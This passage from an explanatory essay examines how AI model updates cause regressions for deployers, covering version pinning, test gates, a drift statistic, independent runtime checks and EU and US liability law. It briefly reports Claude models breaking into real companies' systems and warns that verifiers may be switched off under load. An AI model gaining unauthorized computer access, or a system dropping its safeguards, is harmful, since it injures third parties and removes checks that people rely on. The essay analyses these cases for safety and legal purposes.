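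They also admit that they chose the thresholds by intuition. A threshold can easily be too lenient or too strict. A model that breaks a rule in 20 percent of runs has a 33 percent chance of passing five runs in a row (0.8⁵). A model that complies 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a gate that requires a perfect score would usually reject it.

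A customer who rewrites the prompt to get an update through the gate has to run all the tests again. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested prompt changes on two small open models. Stricter output-format instructions helped both models extract data. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, one model answered from supplied documents with proper citations in 9 of 30 cases, down from 26.

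The gate also depends on pinning, because a customer can refuse an update only if the old version remains available. If the developer changes something without announcing it, the customer can only repeat the tests regularly and hope to notice the change.

### Counting changed outcomes

Every test in a production contract needs somebody to think of it first, and nobody at the invoice company had thought about duplicates. A cruder method avoids this difficulty. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper from November, propose a *drift statistic*, the share of requests whose outcome changes from one version of a system to the next:

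D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. To estimate D, the customer runs both versions on the same requests and calculates the fraction of outcomes that differ. If 15 of 500 outcomes change, the estimate is 3 percent, and the true rate is probably between about 2 and 5 percent.

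If a customer checks 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no changes, they can rule out only rates of change above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no changes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. For 100 requests, which Commey suggests as a practical minimum for a test set in an early project, the limit is about 3 percent.

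The invoice update changed 40 outcomes in 10,000, a D of 0.4 percent. In a random sample of 300 invoices, the company would have had a 30 percent chance of seeing no change at all. With just five known duplicates, it would almost certainly have seen one, because the update changed the outcome for 80 percent of duplicates. But a company that already knew to test duplicates would have had little need for D. It would have been better to run a whole month's invoices through both versions. That would have produced a list of 40 changed decisions, all on duplicates, without anyone having to guess what to look for. The test would probably have cost less than 40,000 euros a month.

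Someone still has to read the list of changed outcomes because, as Abbas and colleagues stress, a change is not in itself a failure, and the new outcome may be better. Some changes will also be random. If the customer runs the old version twice and gets different outcomes on ten of the 500 requests, 15 differences between the old and new versions are little evidence that the new version behaves differently.

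The statistic also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. The reporting tool that received an empty "post_body" would have recorded an answer both before and after the update, so D would have counted only cases where the new model asked a question. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the correctness of answers separately, which again requires defining a correct answer.

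Before release, the developer usually can't compare the old and new versions on customers' requests because it doesn't have those requests. Customers have them but must wait for the new version, so early access would let them run the comparison while the old version is still the default.

### Notices

Notices take little effort, and only the developer can give an early one. But Anthropic could not have announced that reasoning was being deleted on every turn, because it didn't know. Chishti and colleagues add that release notes describe general improvements and rarely list regressions.

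A notice can also fail to change what people do. After lowering the default effort in Claude Code, Anthropic explained the change inside the product, added messages at startup and made the setting easy to reach. Most users kept the new default. Some may have preferred it, but enough complained that Anthropic reversed the decision. A more useful notice would show customers examples of their own requests that the new version handles differently, if they have agreed to share them.

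### Checks while the system runs

Pinning and gates work before an update, but a check on each action keeps working afterward, whatever has changed. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating text generation from the authority to act. For example, an assistant might draft the explanation for a refund while a separate check determines whether the refund is issued.

They compare such arrangements by their expected cost per request, which for the invoices is roughly

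c + q·h + p·L

where c is the cost of running the system, q the share of invoices that go to the clerk, h the cost of one review, p the share that end in a wrong payment and L the loss from each. Suppose that a simple program holds every invoice that looks like a second bill. It holds the 50 duplicates and also 200 legitimate second installments. If a review costs five euros, the clerk makes no mistakes, and we ignore c, the monthly costs are as follows.

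| Arrangement | Paid without review | Duplicates paid | Reviews | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version alone | 10,000 | 50 | 0 euros | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Old version alone | 9,960 | 10 | 200 euros | 10,000 euros | 10,200 euros |
| New version with the program | 9,750 | 0 | 1,250 euros | 0 euros | 1,250 euros |

The program is the best remedy here by a wide margin, and it would work equally well with the next version of the model. It would also satisfy an STPA constraint that the company must not approve a duplicate bill. However, the calculation covers only a failure that somebody has already identified, and it counts only the company's losses. Abbas and colleagues would count less than 1,000 euros per duplicate, because the supplier gains what the company loses. For harms that have no defensible price, such as a severe medical error, they set a maximum probability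 instead of a cost.

Checks can also disappear. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system short of computing capacity may switch off a verifier to keep up. People would then rely on a safeguard that was no longer there, as they did with the Therac-25.

### Training models to stop and ask

A model that recognizes doubtful cases could catch some that no program was written to catch. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring this ability by the share of requests the system handles on its own and the error rate on those requests. The old invoice model handled 99.6 percent on its own with an error rate of 0.1 percent, while the new one handled all of them with an error rate of 0.5 percent. If a model estimates its own uncertainty well, the error rate should fall as it hands over more cases.

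Besides asking a person, the system could consult another source, call a stronger model or use a fixed program to settle the point. Each option has drawbacks, some of which affect other people. When a system declines a task, its operator loses little, but the user still has to do the work. Reviewers have limited attention and tend to trust automated suggestions too much.

*CLEAT* showed that developers can train a model to ask questions, but users may prefer one that asks fewer, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos 5. A deployer that buys a finished model cannot do this training, but it can make sure that the model's questions reach someone.

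Calling the harm an alignment failure points most directly to this last remedy, and therefore to the developer. Calling it a specification failure points to contracts and notices, and calling it an integration failure points to gates and independent checks. For the invoice company, the cheapest effective remedy was the independent check, which it could have built itself even if the model was entirely at fault. The law decides who must pay for a loss, and that may not be the party that could have prevented it.

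### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must adapt their national laws by December 9, 2026. Five days before that deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

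Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its software met its specification, and a foreseeable mismatch with a neighboring system may count as evidence of a defect. But a regression is not automatically a defect. A court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one is already on the market, and this rule would seem to apply even when the better product is the previous version.

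Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defense if the defect comes from an update to software they control, or from the lack of an update that such software needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

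Another defense resembles the argument over Ariane 5. The maker of a defective component is not liable if the defect in the whole product is due to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The injured person can still claim from the manufacturer, which is liable for defective components it chose to include. It is then mainly up to the companies to dispute whether the component or the combination was at fault.

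A defect may be harder to prove when software did what it was supposed to do. Courts presume a defect if the claimant shows an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use, and correct behavior may not look like one. They must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

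None of this would help the invoice company, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can claim only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, loss of private data, and the financial consequences of such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive does not cover money lost this way.

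The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while a leading center-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates conduct before anyone is harmed, and its duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Another duty closely fits the mismatch pattern. If deployers have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop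 using it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, they will apply from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes uses in employment, education and credit assessment, but probably not invoice approval.

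Whether an AI system is a safety component depends largely on its *intended purpose*, which the provider determines. Under the amending regulation, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only for automation or efficiency does not have one. Suppose a factory's scheduling software, intended only for efficiency, happens to stop machines when somebody stands too close, and the staff come to rely on this. Their reliance would not make the software a safety component.

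Under Article 25 of the act, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants would have to meet those duties itself.

### Negligence in the United States

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the common law of torts, chiefly negligence, to govern the most advanced AI until stronger regulation arrives. A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Even if a model met its specification, the developer may have been careless in choosing that specification or in testing what would happen when a model followed it. This can be hard to prove, because the developer holds most of the evidence and experts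 outside the company often have financial or professional ties to the industry.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *malfunction doctrine* for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots and agents. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. American courts already let juries draw a similar inference of negligence from some accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it.

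"Malfunction" here does not mean a departure from the specification. Ramakrishnan offers two tests, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model did something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it.
- The model violated a "clear or concrete safety expectation" of its user or of third parties.

Under the first test, the Claude models' intrusions into real companies would at least arguably be malfunctions, even though Anthropic had told the models to attack a target, because unauthorized access to a computer can be a crime. The companies might still have trouble recovering their costs. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical case in which a model repeatedly enters a database and damages nothing, but the owner has to pay for an investigation. The owner has no redress under existing tort law unless a court recognizes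 a new duty.

The second test comes closest of these rules to protecting a deployment assumption, but the assumption must be clear and concern safety. A patient's belief that a medical assistant will not recommend a lethal dose would qualify. The clerk's belief that the model holds most duplicates probably would not, because nobody had stated it and only money was at stake. US law has no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to models that commit something like fraud, and perhaps to some that make mistaken contract offers, but paying a bill twice is neither. The invoice company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

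Liability may also weaken the other remedies. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating the harm they cause and disclosing what they find. A frank postmortem that helps customers correct their assumptions also helps anyone who wants to sue. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose additional damages on developers who fail to investigate or disclose, but doubts this would be enough. The paper concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.
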